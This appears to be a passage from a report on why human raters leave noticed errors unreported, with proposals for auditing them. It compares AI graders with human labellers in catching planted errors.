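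In the debriefing, the researchers asked every participant whether they had noticed each mistake, whether they had thought it a safety problem, and why they had said nothing. For the three mistakes that required speaking up, participants noticed the problem 66% of the time, but voiced only 28% of the problems they noticed. In every 100 cases, they therefore missed the problem in about 34, noticed it but said nothing in about 47, and spoke up in about 19. Even when they spoke up, many only hinted at the problem. For the second drug, 64% noticed the problem and said nothing, and fewer than 2% objected clearly.

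You can't get this kind of breakdown from a log of ratings. Here, more warnings were lost because participants kept quiet than because they missed the error. But some of the 47 were probably cases of uncertainty rather than silence. Some participants said they had been puzzled but assumed the doctor knew best, and others had trusted the doctor without checking the order against what they knew. When asked why they had kept quiet, 37% could give no reason.

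Participants also answered the questions after learning that the mistakes were deliberate, so some may have wrongly claimed to have noticed them or, as St.Pierre and colleagues warn, denied noticing. The percentages don't apply to chatbot raters, because a junior doctor facing a superior has more reason to hold back than a rater correcting a chatbot.

A developer could adapt the test for raters as follows:

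1. Put known errors into ordinary-looking tasks and record the raters' verdicts.
2. Soon afterwards, have an outside researcher show each rater some of the same answers again, with and without planted errors, but without revealing which are which.
3. Ask what the rater noticed the first time, where it was, and how sure they were that it was wrong.
4. Pay the same fee whatever the rater says, and never pass individual answers to the employer.

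The answers without errors show how often raters claim to have noticed something that wasn't there. A second group can show how many errors people find only on a second look. Suppose raters flag 40 of 100 planted errors at work and name another 25 in private. The second group judges the same answers twice, with nothing to lose by flagging. They flag 60 errors the first time and 6 of the remaining 40 the second time, so a second look reveals 15% of missed errors. If the same is true of the first group, they missed about 41 errors at work and found about 6 of those on the second look, which means they noticed the other 19 of the 25 at work but didn't report them.

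No published study of paid AI raters appears to have done all this. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) came fairly close. In that study, 12 experts scored teaching videos and then saw an AI's scores, 26 of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts rated how far they agreed with each AI score and could separately revise their own, so the study recorded both what they thought of the AI's score and what they did about it. Their agreement ratings distinguished a planted error from a sound score about 77% of the time (50% would be guessing). But the experts faced no penalty for disagreeing, so the study can't show how pay or fear would have changed their answers.

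### Whether AI graders can fill the gap

An AI grader doesn't lose wages by writing a long comment and has no supervisor to fear, so developers have a reason to use one. Some already train models on AI graders' choices. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) lists two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, whose creators used GPT-4 in place of human raters. Automatic checks depend on raters even less. If a program fails a sound test, the failure is recorded whether or not a rater reports it. Someone still has to write the test, though, and it will consistently miss any fault it doesn't cover.

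AI models can find human errors in data. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), groups of language models helped reveal label error rates of 6% to 21% in existing datasets. When the models were more than 95% confident that a human label was wrong, they were right over two-thirds of the time. Performance varies greatly between systems. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested systems on scientific papers with planted errors. The strongest systems detected 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest found fewer than 5% of the blatant ones.

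Different AI systems can also miss the same errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak could see this pattern only by knowing what had been deleted, because comparing the systems' lists could not have revealed it. The study didn't measure false alarms, so it is unclear how many correct passages the systems flagged as errors.

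People catch some problems that AI graders don't. In the Japanese medical project, a language model detected contradictory criteria, but *JHealthBench-L* reports that only the physicians noticed when criteria were clinically redundant or demanded too much detail.

When developers compare a grader with human labels to decide whether to trust it, any error it catches that the humans left unreported counts as a mistake by the grader. For HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more closely than they agreed with one another (0.707 against 0.681, where 1 is perfect), a result that *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reproduced. This is good evidence that the grader can stand in for a physician, but it can't show that the grader catches errors physicians leave unreported. In its data-labelling tests, *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) explicitly counts an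 AI label as an error whenever it disagrees with the human one.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are false, and human raters flag 60 of them and none of the correct ones. An AI grader flags 90 of the false answers, including 54 of those 60, and ten correct ones. Of its 100 flags, 90 are right, but only 54 match the human labels. Scored against those labels, a grader that copied the raters exactly would get a perfect score. If the developer adjusts the better grader until it matches the raters, it will learn to accept the 36 false answers that it had flagged and the raters had not.

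Using one AI to check another avoids the human raters' omissions but may introduce others. For *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026), Claude Opus 5 judged 45 pairs of products that three other AI models had already ranked, and it agreed with 43 of the labels. The paper calls this a consistency check, not an estimate of accuracy. AI labels can agree with people much less often. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a paper on grammar correction, human annotators judged 50 pairs on which three AI judges had been unanimous. The annotators reached a consensus on 31 pairs, and the AI label matched it on 24 of those 31.

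Adding a person at the end doesn't necessarily help. Munir and colleagues found that annotators increasingly verify a machine's labels instead of writing their own, and that they are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the extra work of disagreeing. Because of this automation bias, a worker will probably accept a false answer that the AI has accepted.

A developer can get more from an AI grader by having an expert review its disagreements with raters. In the example with 1,000 answers, raters accepted 940, and the AI grader flagged 46 of those. An expert who reviewed just these 46 would find 36 of the 40 errors the raters had let through. The developer could then ask the raters privately, with no penalty, which of the 36 they had noticed.
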